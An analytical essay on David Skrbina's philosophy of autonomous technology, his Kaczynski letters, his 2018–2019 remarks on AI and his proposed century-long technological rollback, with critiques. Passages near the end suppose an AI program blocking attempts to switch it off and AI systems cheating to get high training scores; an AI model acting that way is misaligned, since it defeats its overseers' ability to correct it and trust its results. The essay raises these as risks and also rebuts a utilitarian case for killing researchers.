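# David Skrbina on advanced AI as the culmination of autonomous technology

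## Skrbina's claim that technology directs itself

David Skrbina is an American philosopher who argues that technology develops by its own rules and is slipping out of human control, an idea known as autonomous technology. It is closely related to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Skrbina holds both views and goes further than most people who do, because he traces the process back beyond the earliest human tools to the formation of the first atoms. In his argument, advanced AI is the point at which technology stops serving human purposes and begins to serve its own. His direct comments on AI are limited to some passages in a 2015 book and some remarks in interviews from 2018 and 2019. Most of his claims about AI depend on his general thesis about technology.

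### Career and the letters to Kaczynski

Skrbina took a master's degree in applied mathematics at the University of Michigan before turning to philosophy. He received a doctorate from the University of Bath in 2001, as he recounts in *metaphysics of technology and panpsychism*, an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall. He taught at Michigan's Dearborn campus from 2003 to 2018, according to the notes to a podcast, *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022). His main work on the subject, *The Metaphysics of Technology*, came out in 2015.

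One of Skrbina's first projects at Dearborn was a course on the philosophy of technology, which no campus of the university had ever offered. He wanted recent critics on the reading list, which led him to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and he threatened more bombings to make American newspapers print his manifesto against technological society. Skrbina wrote to him in prison in late 2003. In a podcast interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, *Manifold Episode #7* (2019), Skrbina said that he received a one-page reply after two weeks and a twenty-page one two weeks later. The two exchanged more than a hundred letters, and Skrbina edited Kaczynski's book *Technological Slavery*, which includes about a hundred pages of them.

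Skrbina told Hsu that he had never condoned Kaczynski's crimes and did not agree with everything Kaczynski says, and that the ideas were far older than Kaczynski. Late in the conversation, Hsu pressed him on whether someone who fully accepts the thesis could still condemn the killings. Skrbina called it an open question. He said a utilitarian could in principle defend killing some people to save most of humanity, but that he had not made that argument himself and most reasonable thinkers would say things had not reached that point.

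Skrbina was more deeply influenced by Jacques Ellul, the French theologian and social critic whose *The Technological Society* he read closely as a student in the 1980s. Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous and had come to govern every side of modern life, whatever a country's politics. According to the publisher's summary of Skrbina's book, Ellul was right but neglected the metaphysical underpinnings of his argument, which Skrbina tries to supply in the book.

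### Techne, logos and the pantechnikon

Skrbina starts from the two Greek roots of "technology": *techne*, or making, and *logos*, the rational order that some early Greek philosophers thought was at work in the whole cosmos. He defines both very broadly. He told Marshall that techne need not create anything from nothing, and that rearranging existing elements into a new configuration is enough. Logos is an intelligent ordering principle, which he would rather describe in present-day terms of energy, structure and complexity. He combines the two to define technology as the process by which order comes to exist. "Every act of creation is a technological act," Skrbina writes on the first page of his first chapter, and he soon concludes that reality itself, in the broadest sense, is something technological. He calls the universe, seen this way, the pantechnikon.

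Skrbina defines techne as any ordering of material into a new form, which removes the line between natural and human making. Atoms assemble into stars, stars produce the heavier elements, and these go on to form planets, complex molecules and life. Skrbina counts each step as techne, with human tools as the latest. He sides with Heraclitus and the Stoics, who saw one ordering power in both nature and craft, against Aristotle, who kept the works of the two apart. On the same grounds, he rejects Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology is a break with everything before it. He also notes that animals use tools.

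Skrbina also calls the process intelligent because he is a panpsychist, meaning he believes that mind is present in all things to some degree. His main argument is that mind could not have come from matter that had none. He asks Marshall how an ancient animal with no inner life could have had offspring that suddenly had one. He finds it more likely that mind was faintly present from the start and grew more complex along with everything else. So when his book defines technology as "mindful creation", the word "mindful" applies to stars as well as engineers.

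In his answer to Marshall, Skrbina uses physics to explain why order should keep growing. As the universe expands, a temperature difference grows between matter and radiation, and this difference works like an enormous heat engine. Wherever energy is plentiful, matter organises itself into dissipative structures, such as hurricanes and living cells, which keep their form by using up a flow of energy. Skrbina concludes that the universe "strives for order". According to a reviewer of the book, Skrbina ranks this striving with gravity and thermodynamics as a constant of nature that in no way depends on human agency, and he expects order to prevail in the long run.

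The first half of this is ordinary science, but the second half goes beyond it. A dissipative structure lasts only as long as it receives energy, and it maintains its order by producing more disorder around it. Total disorder rises under the laws of thermodynamics, so on the usual forecast order declines in the long run. Physics supports the claim that structure can be expected where there is a rich source of energy, which is much weaker than the claim that the universe has a goal.

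Skrbina's determinism follows from his view that the growth of order runs through everything. Human beings are among its products, and their toolmaking is one way it continues. He told Marshall that people take part in the process, but "we don't control it in any ultimate sense". He thinks they must advance technology because the drive to do so is part of the structure of their being.

Skrbina also says that people still have options. They can oppose the process for a time, and dismantling the technological system through his proposed managed rollback might gain them decades, centuries or even millennia. This seems to contradict the claim that we "literally cannot help ourselves". On a charitable reading, he means a constant pressure that people can still resist, much as a shelf can hold a book up against gravity for a hundred years. But then "determinism" is too strong a word, because people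 who can hold off the process for a thousand years still have a great deal to decide.

### Why he calls the present system only semi-autonomous

Skrbina's description of the present is more cautious than his metaphysics. He told Hsu in 2019 that technology is in a "semi-autonomous state", in which it develops by its own rules and imperatives but people "also have a controlling role" in its course. This fits his division of history into a long anthropogenic phase, in which people made tools for human ends, and an autogenic phase still to come, in which technology makes itself.

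Skrbina thinks people still drive technology forward for now, mainly through governments and militaries. Technology is a means of handling energy and information, he argues, so those in power have good reason to want more of it. They seek short-term advantage, and either do not understand the wider effects or do not care about them. The result is what he calls a ratcheting forward of the whole system.

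Skrbina offers two kinds of evidence that the people pushing technology forward do not really control it. The first is that technology often brings the opposite of what people wanted. Devices meant to save time end up consuming it, and safety measures create new dangers. In a 2018 interview that Kevin Barrett later published as *David Skrbina*, he described a self-growing system "almost beyond our control", in which things happen that nobody planned. The second is the limits of the human mind. People evolved in small bands with simple tools, he told Hsu, and they think in immediate, nearly tribal terms. A few can reason about long-term trends in the abstract, but society as a whole cannot act on them. He dates the real acceleration of technology to the Industrial Revolution, when new sources of energy gave the system something like a life of its own.

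Rival armies, short-sighted officials and a public that cannot picture the next century would be enough to produce a system that nobody steers, even if there were no striving in the universe. This is probably the strongest part of Skrbina's case, but it fits poorly with the rest, because armies and ministries are institutions, and institutions can change their rules. Unplanned side effects are also weaker evidence than he supposes. When a farmer drains a marsh and loses the fish, we conclude that he foresaw badly, without attributing purposes to the ditch.

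### The constructivist objection

Social constructivism is the opposing view that people and institutions decide what technology becomes. Its adherents study how particular devices took their form, and they keep finding human choices behind results that seem inevitable in hindsight. Skrbina takes the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg as a representative of this view, but Feenberg concedes more than the constructivist label suggests. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, an essay that predates Skrbina's book, he agrees that technology is not neutral and that the tools people use shape their way of life. He even finds Heidegger's claim that we are caught in the grip of our own techniques "all too believable".

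Feenberg rejects the further conclusion that technology's course is fated. He argues that Heidegger and the German social theorist Jürgen Habermas try to derive a whole theory of history from a few abstract traits that all technical action shares. As a result, "technology rigidifies into destiny" and can be reformed only at the edges. Feenberg complains that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he cannot tell electricity from atom bombs. He himself holds that societies can build different values into the design of modern technology, so the question is always which technology to have. In his view, machines have not taken over, but people keep choosing them over every alternative and, with each choice, make many others without noticing.

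Feenberg was not writing about Skrbina, but his complaint fits Skrbina even better than it fits Heidegger. Skrbina's concept of technology includes stars and cells as well as power stations, so it is even less useful for distinguishing one power station from another.

According to the reviewer, Skrbina answers that attention to the human role misses the larger metaphysical context. This answer rests on an argument about method, which he makes at length in his first chapter. He thinks present-day analytic philosophy is a technological way of thinking that breaks things into parts, looks for functions and values neutrality. In his view, philosophers who apply this method to technology will find a collection of separate tools, each harmless in itself and under somebody's control. Skrbina calls this a conflict of interest. He quotes colleagues who deny that technology has any essence, and one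 who dismisses Ellul's thesis as too overarching and too remote to be credible. He takes their impatience as a symptom, writing that technology "prefers" that we focus on details.

The worry about method has some merit, since someone who studies only bicycles and light bulbs will not notice a trend in technology as a whole. But it is a poor reply to Feenberg. First, every detailed study that finds human choice becomes further proof of how deeply technology has captured the researcher, so no finding could count against the thesis. Second, even if Skrbina has described the larger context correctly, it is compatible with the constructivist's explanation, just as architects still choose the floor plan although gravity is part of the context of every building.

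The social shaping of technology, a milder position between the two camps, holds that technology and society influence each other. According to the reviewer, Skrbina would reject this position as well. But in 2019 Skrbina described to Hsu both rules internal to technology and a controlling human role, which comes very close to it.

Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger and others of lapsing into mysticism, yet the reviewer finds it hard to see how a universal techne-logos that drives all coming-to-be is anything else. In his defence, Skrbina ties the idea to energy gradients and openly says that he is after a "visionary, even speculative framework". But heat engines and dissipative structures explain why complexity appears without involving any purposes. The purposes come from his panpsychism, which he told Marshall cannot by its nature be disproven, and he counts this in its favour. A reader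 who does not already accept panpsychism has little reason to believe that the universe is trying to do anything.

### From cosmic order to particular machines

Suppose that Skrbina is right, though, and order really does tend to increase everywhere. Would it follow that any given technology is beyond control?

A universal tendency towards order would not by itself give Skrbina a law about machines, because many kinds of order would satisfy it. A rainforest is highly ordered, and so is a village with iron ploughs. Clearing the forest to build a factory adds structure in one place and destroys it in another, and the account of techne and logos does not establish which of the two the universe tends towards. If the law concerns complexity as such, one could use it to argue for leaving the forest alone. To get a law about machines, Skrbina has to assume that order will from now on grow mainly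 through human industry and what comes after it. That assumption is a forecast about the history of one planet and needs ordinary evidence to support it.

Skrbina's claim is about technology as a whole, so it is compatible with people stopping particular technologies. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer, and production of them all but ended. Skrbina could correctly reply that industry switched to other chemicals and that refrigeration kept spreading. Whether people can stop a particular technology depends on who profits from it, how easily others can copy it and what could replace it.

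A different worry is that belief in inevitability may help to bring it about. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warns that people who think they cannot resist a trend will give up their part in deciding how to use technology. This criticism applies only partly to Skrbina, who told Barrett that to sit back and call the outcome destiny is "just suicide". But he also describes what he asks people to fight as written into their nature, and some readers will surely take that as a reason not to resist.

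### Kevin Kelly and the missing premises

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, has nearly the same metaphysics as Skrbina but is delighted by it, which is the clearest sign that Skrbina's gloom does not come from his metaphysics. Kelly uses the word "technium" for technology taken as a single system. On *The Technium*, the website where he developed the idea, he describes it as an accumulating field in which digital networks rest on an industrial layer that supplies copper and electricity, and the industrial layer rests on farming, which has changed little in 8,000 years.

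Kelly lists the main claims of his 2010 book in a short piece about it, Cool Tools' *What Technology Wants*, and much of the list resembles Skrbina's view. Kelly says that technology originated in the Big Bang, came before humans and will continue beyond them, has urges of its own as a system, and progresses inevitably. He is the stricter determinist in one respect, because he thinks technologies cannot be banned, whereas Skrbina thinks people could dismantle a great many. But Kelly calls technology "an overwhelming positive force in human culture" and infers a moral duty to increase it, because more technology means more opportunities for more people.

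So the pessimism needs premises of its own, and Skrbina supplies some. He thinks that humans are still genetically hunter-gatherers and that modern conditions therefore make them ill. He also thinks that the system damages the rest of nature and that its growing power brings a growing risk of catastrophe. These claims are empirical. Hsu readily granted the one about catastrophic risk, but the one about mental health is shakier. Skrbina told him that about a tenth of Americans take prescription antidepressants and that the ancient Greeks had no word for depression. Hsu's co-host doubted that the missing word would prove much, and the Hippocratic writers did have a word for something very like depression, melancholia, which they used for lasting fear and sadness.

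Earlier in the conversation, after the co-host brought up the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hsu explained Pinker's claim that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. Skrbina answered that nobody would get hurt in a perfect prison either. He and Kelly disagree here about values, with Kelly emphasizing the options that technology opens up and Skrbina the dignity and independence he believes people lose by living inside it.

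## Where AI enters the argument

AI enters Skrbina's argument at the last stage of his history of technology, when people lose the controlling role he still granted them in 2019. Dave Seng, who suspected Skrbina of mysticism, summarises the two phases of that history in his 2016 review, *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology*, citing pages 205 to 208 of the book.

The anthropogenic phase began when humans learned to control fire and make simple tools, and it lasted until about the year 1200. Its tools served human purposes and helped societies and cultures flourish. In the autogenic phase, technology will become autonomous, improving and evolving by itself. It will include intelligent, self-aware computers, nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) and creations of biotechnology, all serving their own purposes. Humans will be their servants and raw material. Skrbina expected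 this phase to arrive soon.

AI is only one of three technologies on this list. The grouping was familiar by 2015, since the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together in a widely read 2000 essay. Skrbina's list was still broad in 2018, when he named "super AI", environmental toxins and global warming as dangers to human existence. But AI has the best claim of the three technologies to mark a new phase, because a machine that can do research could also design the other two.

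### The missing centuries

The scheme leaves about eight centuries unexplained. If the first phase ended around 1200 and the second, autogenic phase still lay ahead in 2015, the printing press, the steam engine and the electrical grid belong to neither. It seems most natural to treat these centuries as a long transition, which would fit Skrbina's description of present technology as "semi-autonomous". Seng's wording, that the autogenic phase "has not been fully realized yet", would also allow it to have begun in 1200 and still be unfolding, but people designed and built every steam engine, so it would be odd to count one as technology making itself. Skrbina also dates the real acceleration to the Industrial Revolution, and Seng reports no reason for putting the break more than five centuries earlier.

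Part of the problem is that Skrbina conflates who makes a technology with whose purposes it serves. An eighteenth-century cotton mill was built entirely by people, but it benefited its owner far more than the children who worked in it. If Skrbina thinks much of modern technology is like the mill, that would explain why he ends the happy phase long before machines can make themselves.

Conversely, a computer that designs its own successors might go on serving people. AI companies hope to achieve roughly this through alignment, which is work on making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Such a machine fits neither of the two phases. Skrbina has made no known statement about alignment, so it is unclear whether he thinks it impossible or did not consider it.

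### Butler's letter and Dyson's book

The idea that machines will outgrow their makers is much older than computers. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to the 1860s, when a few writers began to apply Darwin's newly published theory to technology. They start with Samuel Butler, an English author who worked in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the same history, Butler obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and in late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the same paper on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. Skrbina brought up the letter in his 2018 interview with Barrett but dated it to 1859, the year Darwin's book was published.

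In the letter, which also appears in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler argues that machines had advanced quickly, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship, while animals and plants had progressed slowly. He suggests that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things, so that the watch, for example, may one day drive the clock to extinction. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expects this power to do for machines what intelligence did for humans. He concludes that humans will eventually be the inferior race and will be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

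This is a gentler future than Skrbina's autogenic phase. Butler's machines have no evil passions, and they treat their humans kindly because they depend on them for food, repairs and offspring. Skrbina told Barrett that people surviving as pets was "a very optimistic outlook". Butler wrote that machines would depend entirely on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought very remote, although machines were already helping to make other machines. Once machines can do without human help, they lose their reason to be kind. Whether they still need that help is also a more exact test of whether technology has become autogenic than anything in Seng's summary.

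Butler ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this. Two years later he published another piece in the same newspaper, "Lucubratio Ebria", which takes nearly the opposite view, treating machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies. On this view, a human being with tools is a "vertebrate machinate mammal" and has no rival species to fear. The rapid improvement of machines fits both views equally well, but Skrbina mentioned only the first.

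The mechanism also poses a difficulty, because selection by usefulness resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild, and breeders mostly get dogs that suit them. Selection alone should therefore produce machines that serve people, unless people select for something other than what is good for them. Breeders who chose flat-faced dogs for their looks ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. Something similar can happen with AI, because developers reinforce whatever scores well in training, and a system that has learned to game the score will also score well. Butler's analogy is probably stronger today than it was in 1863, and it doesn't depend on a cosmic tendency towards order.

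Dyson, a historian of technology, took both the title and the outlook of *Darwin among the machines* from Butler's letter. According to Salon's review (1997), he suggested that machine intelligence might emerge "undirected and unplanned" as the internet grew, whereas many scientists had expected it to come out of a laboratory as a cleverly written program. Dyson wrote in his introduction, "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines" (quoted in Third Bit's blog post *Global Intelligence*, 2008). Skrbina's pantechnikon is close to a full-length defence of that suspicion.

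Dyson was about half right. Company laboratories built today's leading systems deliberately and with large budgets. But they trained them on text that millions of people had put on the internet for other reasons, and did not program most of the systems' abilities one by one.

### What Skrbina said about AI in 2018

Barrett promotes conspiracy theories, and the transcript he published is abridged and lightly edited, so it is useful mainly for Skrbina's own words. In it, Skrbina said that the threat from AI was "definitely real" and cited the worries of the physicist Stephen Hawking, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as evidence. He said that many such people had inside knowledge and that things were probably even worse than they thought.

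Skrbina's appeal to Hawking, Gates and Musk is weak support for his argument. Hawking did not build AI systems. Gates and Musk were closer to the industry, but Skrbina did not explain what they knew or why it should worry anyone. The appeal is also odd because Skrbina thinks the people pushing technology forward do not understand where it is going.

Skrbina argued that armies find it very hard to turn people into killers on a large scale, and that the attempt causes psychological disorders. AI and robotics were advancing much faster than any way of conditioning soldiers, so he guessed that militaries would give up on the soldiers and leave the killing to machines. Videos of humanoid robots running, jumping and doing backflips had shocked him, and he expected "serious trouble really quick" once such robots also had intelligence and autonomy. He said Americans did not mind drones over the Middle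 East but would think differently when drones were shooting people in Detroit or Madison, Wisconsin.

These fears mix the danger of people using machines to harm others with the danger of machines escaping human control. A drone that kills people in Detroit on somebody's orders still serves a human purpose, however vile, and a government could build one without losing control of it. Skrbina came closer to describing the autogenic phase when Barrett imagined a war in which rival elites wiped each other out. Skrbina replied that the robots would still be there with nobody to command them, and "now they're calling the shots".

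His guess about military demand has held up fairly well. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, on 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts, after it refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance and certain autonomous weapons. The pressure to automate killing is real, but here it came from officials, and other people resisted it.

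### Whether it matters if machines have minds

Skrbina's panpsychism gives him a worry many critics of AI do not share, that machines might be conscious and want to replace us. People who think computers can never be conscious are sometimes reassured by that belief, since a thing with no inner life cannot want anything. When Barrett suggested that on the panpsychist view machines would be just as conscious as humans, Skrbina agreed that this would make matters worse. He said there would be real intentionality behind the systems, along with a kind of will, a set of beliefs and "a moral code which is very different from our sense of morals", though he twice added the condition "if that's true".

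Panpsychism supports only the first step of this reasoning, that the matter in a computer has some degree of mind. It does not follow that the computer as a whole has a single mind, any more than a heap of sand does. Panpsychists have long argued about how small minds could combine into a large one. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, whose theory of consciousness has much in common with panpsychism, hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however cleverly it behaved.

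Even if a computer has a unified inner life, it need not want anything in particular, and if it does want something, its morals need not be far from ours. Butler imagined machines that were morally better than people. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes a completely foreign moral code less likely than it may have seemed in 2018, although a model can repeat what people say about morality without acting on it.

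A simpler problem is that panpsychism attributes minds to everything, including toasters, so it can't explain why an AI system might rebel when a toaster would not. The difference must be that an AI system can plan, write programs and act on the world. Researchers can test for these abilities without deciding whether the machine feels anything.

An AI system does not need a mind to be dangerous. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and almost no one thinks the virus intended to harm them. A program that manages a company's data centres might keep buying up electricity and blocking attempts to switch it off because versions that did so scored better in training. A town that lost its electricity as a result would be no better off if the program had no inner life. The usual case for AI risk rests on goals and abilities rather than on consciousness. Skrbina seems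 to have recognised this. He told Barrett that the system might be "consciously evil" or might be "just doing what it does", and that the outcome would be evil from our perspective.

If advanced computers have rich inner lives, dismantling them might wrong them. Skrbina is a panpsychist who wants to dismantle advanced technology, so he ought to address this possibility, but he does not do so in his known remarks on AI.

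### How far technology makes itself in 2026

Skrbina does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI of the past four years. His latest known interview, the podcast *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina*, dates from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and its published description does not mention AI. Any comparison with the AI of 2026 therefore applies his scheme to systems he has not discussed.

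To be fully autogenic, AI would have to design and train its successors, build their hardware, supply the electricity and pay for it all, without human help. It would also have to do this for purposes of its own.

AI has advanced furthest in design. It now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. But people still set the aims of that research, and finding a problem worth working on is a large part of science.

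The division of labour between AI and people is less clear in training. AI can write the training code and produce some of the data, but people decide which models to train and how much computing power each one gets. AI can also help to find algorithms that get more out of the same chips, so it could probably keep improving for some time on existing hardware. But training a large model still takes a great deal of computing power.

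Advanced AI still depends mostly on people. Its chips require a long chain of specialist suppliers, from the makers of lithography machines to the producers of very pure chemicals. Robots carry the silicon wafers inside the chip factories, but technicians maintain the robots. Construction crews build the data centres and power stations, miners dig the copper, and investors and customers pay for all of this. If all these people stopped working, the models would run only until the electricity failed, probably soon. By Butler's test, machines can now do much of the work of designing new machines but cannot produce them without human help.

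The other two technologies on Skrbina's list are no closer to fulfilling the forecast. Nanomachines that can build copies of themselves from raw materials remain hypothetical. Genetically engineered bacteria have copied themselves since the 1970s without starting a new phase of history, so self-reproduction cannot be enough without considerable intelligence or power.

It is harder to say whether AI has purposes of its own. AI systems sometimes pursue aims that nobody meant to give them, such as getting a high score by cheating, but they learned to do so from scoring that people set up. The autogenic phase, as Seng describes it, seems to require aims that are more independent of people than that.

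Skrbina could reply that needing people is different from obeying them. Kelly makes this point in The Technium, where he calls humans technology's "parents and its gonads". Technology brings people wealth and leisure, which they use to make more technology, so the system grows through them. A flower also needs bees to reproduce, but the bees don't control it. On this view, the engineers and investors are merely the means by which machines currently reproduce.

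This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human involvement guarantees human control. But unlike bees, which cannot discuss whether to stop visiting flowers, engineers, electricity companies and investors can refuse to take part. As long as AI depends on them, enough refusals would halt its growth. It might not take many, since a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines used to make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

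## Why he doubts that AI can be governed, and what he proposes

If AI still depends on engineers, chip makers and investors, governments could try to slow it by regulating them. Skrbina does not discuss any particular AI law in his known remarks. His case against governing AI has to be assembled from five things he wrote or said between 2010 and 2019, most of them about technology in general.

### Five reasons for doubt

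The first premise is that nobody can predict what a technology will do. In his introduction to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), Skrbina writes that Henry Ford could not have foreseen highway deaths, urban sprawl and wars over oil, and that the inventors of aerosol propellants could not have known they would destroy the ozone layer. This is the premise he comes closest to applying to AI, because he had "super AI" in mind as one possible disaster when he told Barrett that people can neither predict nor control the system. The premise implies that a regulator who approves an AI model is partly guessing.

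That is true, but regulators can also act on what they learn later, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons. Unpredictability is a much bigger problem when the harm is irreversible, as it might be if an AI system escaped human control, but that is a reason for stricter rules before release.

Skrbina also thinks that technical fixes tend to bring the opposite of what people wanted, a claim he made about technology in general. One of his examples is a 2007 American government study of 16 educational products, covering more than 9,400 students in 132 schools, which found no improvement in test scores. But this doesn't show that the products made scores worse. Skrbina adds that schools were giving up their laptops as a result, which suggests that institutions can abandon a technology that doesn't work.

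The premise implies that AI safety tools will create dangers of their own. For instance, a company might trust an automated monitor so much that it releases a system it would otherwise have held back. But many fixes work. Skrbina points out that cars kill over 40,000 Americans a year, yet the death rate per mile driven has fallen by about three quarters since the mid-1960s, largely because of seat belts, safer cars and better roads.

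His third reason is competition. When Barrett suggested banning inheritable genetic engineering, Skrbina liked the idea but predicted people would reply that a competitor or an enemy will develop the technology, so "we have no choice". He found it ironic that people who believe they control technology keep saying this. He was talking about competitive technologies in general, and then about military ones, but the argument also applies to AI companies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has built a theory of technological change on this kind of competition.

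If a company says it has "no choice" but to continue, and would gladly stop if its rivals did too, an enforceable agreement would solve its problem. A company that hopes to win the race would continue even if its rivals stopped, so its claim to have no choice is an excuse. Either way, the technology does not determine what the company does. Skrbina himself concludes that limits would have to be international, which is advice on how to regulate.

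Skrbina's fourth reason is that the people who could restrain technology owe their power to it. He told Barrett that "globalists" would fight any rollback because advanced technology is "the basis of their power". The word "globalists" explains very little, but a more sober version of the point is that a government regulating AI may also want it for surveillance and weapons. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. So the premise predicts the gaps in AI law quite well. It does not show that there will be no AI law, because officials who want AI weapons may still want to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists make a virus.

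Finally, Skrbina thinks that human minds are suited to small groups and short time spans, so society cannot deal with slow, large-scale dangers. For AI, this would mean that voters will not demand strict rules until something terrible happens. When Hsu's co-host pointed out that most people would not want to live a thousand years ago, Skrbina replied that the masses tend not to understand such issues and that opinion polls cannot settle them. But in 2010 he cited a poll as a sign of deep public unease, in which 51% of 69,000 North Americans counted as "technological pessimists". If he was right then, regulators have more public support than he acknowledges.

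### A century of dismantling

Skrbina's proposal is much more ambitious than regulating AI. He wants humanity to dismantle advanced technology over about a century, returning to roughly the level of the year 1200. He calls this early Renaissance technology, though most historians would call it medieval. People would give up technologies gradually and get used to living without them.

Skrbina told Hsu that this would take a rough global consensus, perhaps through the United Nations, with each country starting on a timescale that suited it. Countries would withdraw technologies, stop developing new ones, check each other's progress and penalise those that did not cooperate. He admitted that many details still had to be worked out.

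Skrbina thinks a catastrophe will probably have to come first. He told Hsu that it might take 40,000, 400,000 or 4 million deaths to wake people up, and that they would have to blame technology instead of treating the disaster as terrorism or a medical problem. Less than a year later, Covid-19 began to kill millions of people, and the response relied on more technology, including new vaccines and video calling. Skrbina could reply that people didn't see the pandemic as a technological catastrophe, but they might not see an AI catastrophe that way either, especially if criminals had used the AI.

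Skrbina chose a level of technology that he thinks is more than enough for a good intellectual life. He told Hsu that ancient Athens managed with simple machines, agriculture and four or five metals. Hsu objected that Athens relied on slaves, and Skrbina answered that nothing in Greek culture made slavery necessary. He also conceded that going back to 1200 might not be enough and that life before agriculture might be best for people and the planet, so his proposal lacks the clear goal that a treaty would need.

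The bigger problem is the number of people. Skrbina puts the world's population at about 400 million in 1200 and nearly 8 billion in 2019. If medieval technology could again feed only 400 million, the population would have to shrink by about 3% a year for a century. For that to happen without a rise in deaths, women everywhere would need to average fewer than one child each, as in South Korea today, for several generations. Potatoes and other crops that medieval Europe lacked might raise the limit to a billion, but the population would still have to fall by about 2% a year.

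Skrbina called a gradual rollback "relatively benign". When Hsu asked about children dying of whooping cough, he said it remained to be seen whether the change would be a net gain, and that the burden of proof was on the defenders of technology. They do owe an answer on catastrophic risk, but someone who proposes to take antibiotics and vaccines away from 8 billion people also has a burden of proof.

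### How he differs from Kaczynski

Kaczynski also wants to end the technological system, but by revolution. In his foreword to *Technological Slavery*, he argues that only the collapse of technological civilisation can avert a greater disaster, and that the collapse will be worse the longer the system grows. He calls for a movement to bring it about. Skrbina told Hsu that a rapid collapse would kill a lot of people and that he had argued for a more benign alternative.

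Skrbina and Kaczynski differ mainly over whether anyone can manage a way out of the technological system. They differ less over speed than one might expect, since Kaczynski's manifesto allows for a fairly gradual revolution over a few decades. Kaczynski holds that people cannot control, restrain or guide the system's development, so in his view a plan that requires a century of guidance cannot work. Skrbina's plan depends on people being able to provide that guidance, yet he told Hsu that a slow, rational way out seemed unlikely. Kaczynski's view is more consistent on this point, though it leads him to welcome a disaster.

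### What he says about violence

Skrbina does not advocate violence. In his 2010 introduction he calls Kaczynski's tactics deplorable, and he told Hsu that the more rational members of society should work out a non-violent revolution.

Hsu said that if he were fully convinced of Kaczynski's thesis, he would think it justified to kill Bill Gates and AI researchers. Skrbina granted that a utilitarian case for killing was conceivable in principle, but said most reasonable thinkers would deny that the situation had reached that point. He said the argument would require imminent danger and no other solution, and that it might become stronger as catastrophe came closer.

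Skrbina conceded too much to the utilitarian argument for killing researchers, which fails on its own terms, even leaving aside the wrong done to the victims. If technology develops by its own rules, as he believes, killing a researcher would achieve nothing, because someone else would do the work. It would also discredit everyone arguing for a peaceful agreement.

Skrbina also told Hsu that Kaczynski "never advocates violence, ever" in his writings, and that the bombings and the manifesto were completely separate events. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 96 of the manifesto, where Kaczynski writes that publishers would probably have rejected his text if he had never done anything violent, and that to make a lasting impression on the public, "we've had to kill people". The passage appears in *Unabomber Condensed*, an abridged reprint from Agenda Publications. The Washington Post's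 1995 edition of the manifesto, titled *Industrial Society and Its Future* and signed "FC", opens with a note on the bomb threat that led to its publication.

Skrbina is right in the narrow sense that Kaczynski does not tell readers in paragraph 96 to kill anyone, and Kaczynski writes elsewhere in the manifesto that the revolution "may or may not" use violence. But Kaczynski does justify his own murders, and in the 2010 foreword he asks for a movement that does not rule out "the most extreme forms of action". His other prison writings are weak evidence either way, since Skrbina told Barrett that the authorities did not let Kaczynski write about violence. Skrbina also told Hsu that Kaczynski sent the bombs to get the manifesto published, so the bombings and the manifesto were hardly separate.

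Some readers have taken Kaczynski's violence as part of his message. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, describes Luigi Mangione as the killer of an American health insurance executive in 2024. He writes that Mangione admired Kaczynski's ideas but complained in his journals that Kaczynski had killed too indiscriminately. Sagar adds that probably nobody will ever know how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione.

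### The hosts' objections

Hsu and his co-host thought the rollback would fail even if many countries wanted it. Hsu first objected that countries that kept their technology would dominate those that gave it up. He ranked China as the most aggressive developer of new technology, followed by the United States and then Europe. He also said that a power that gave up advanced weapons might lose its independence.

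Skrbina replied that an agreement would have to protect countries that went first, and that they could defend their economies with laws and trade barriers. He also expected China to suffer from its own technology, through psychological stress and local catastrophes. But trade barriers would not stop a military attack, and China's future troubles would not protect its neighbours in the meantime.

Hsu then asked how anyone could enforce the agreement without advanced technology. He pointed out that the great powers use huge nuclear arsenals to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Once the world had given up its satellites, he argued, a small group in North Korea could secretly build missiles and take over. Skrbina answered that countries could proceed in stages and verify each one, as they do in nuclear disarmament.

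This is a reasonable answer for the early decades, because countries could give up their satellites last. It is weaker for the final stage, when a country that cheated would gain the most and the others would be losing the means to catch it. Nuclear disarmament has not solved this problem either. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the nuclear powers have kept enough to destroy each other.

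The co-host's last objection was that people would still know how to rebuild. Skrbina replied that they could not rebuild, because industrial society had depended on easily accessible fossil fuels and "those are gone". He said that within a few decades, extracting the remaining fuel would take more energy than it would yield.

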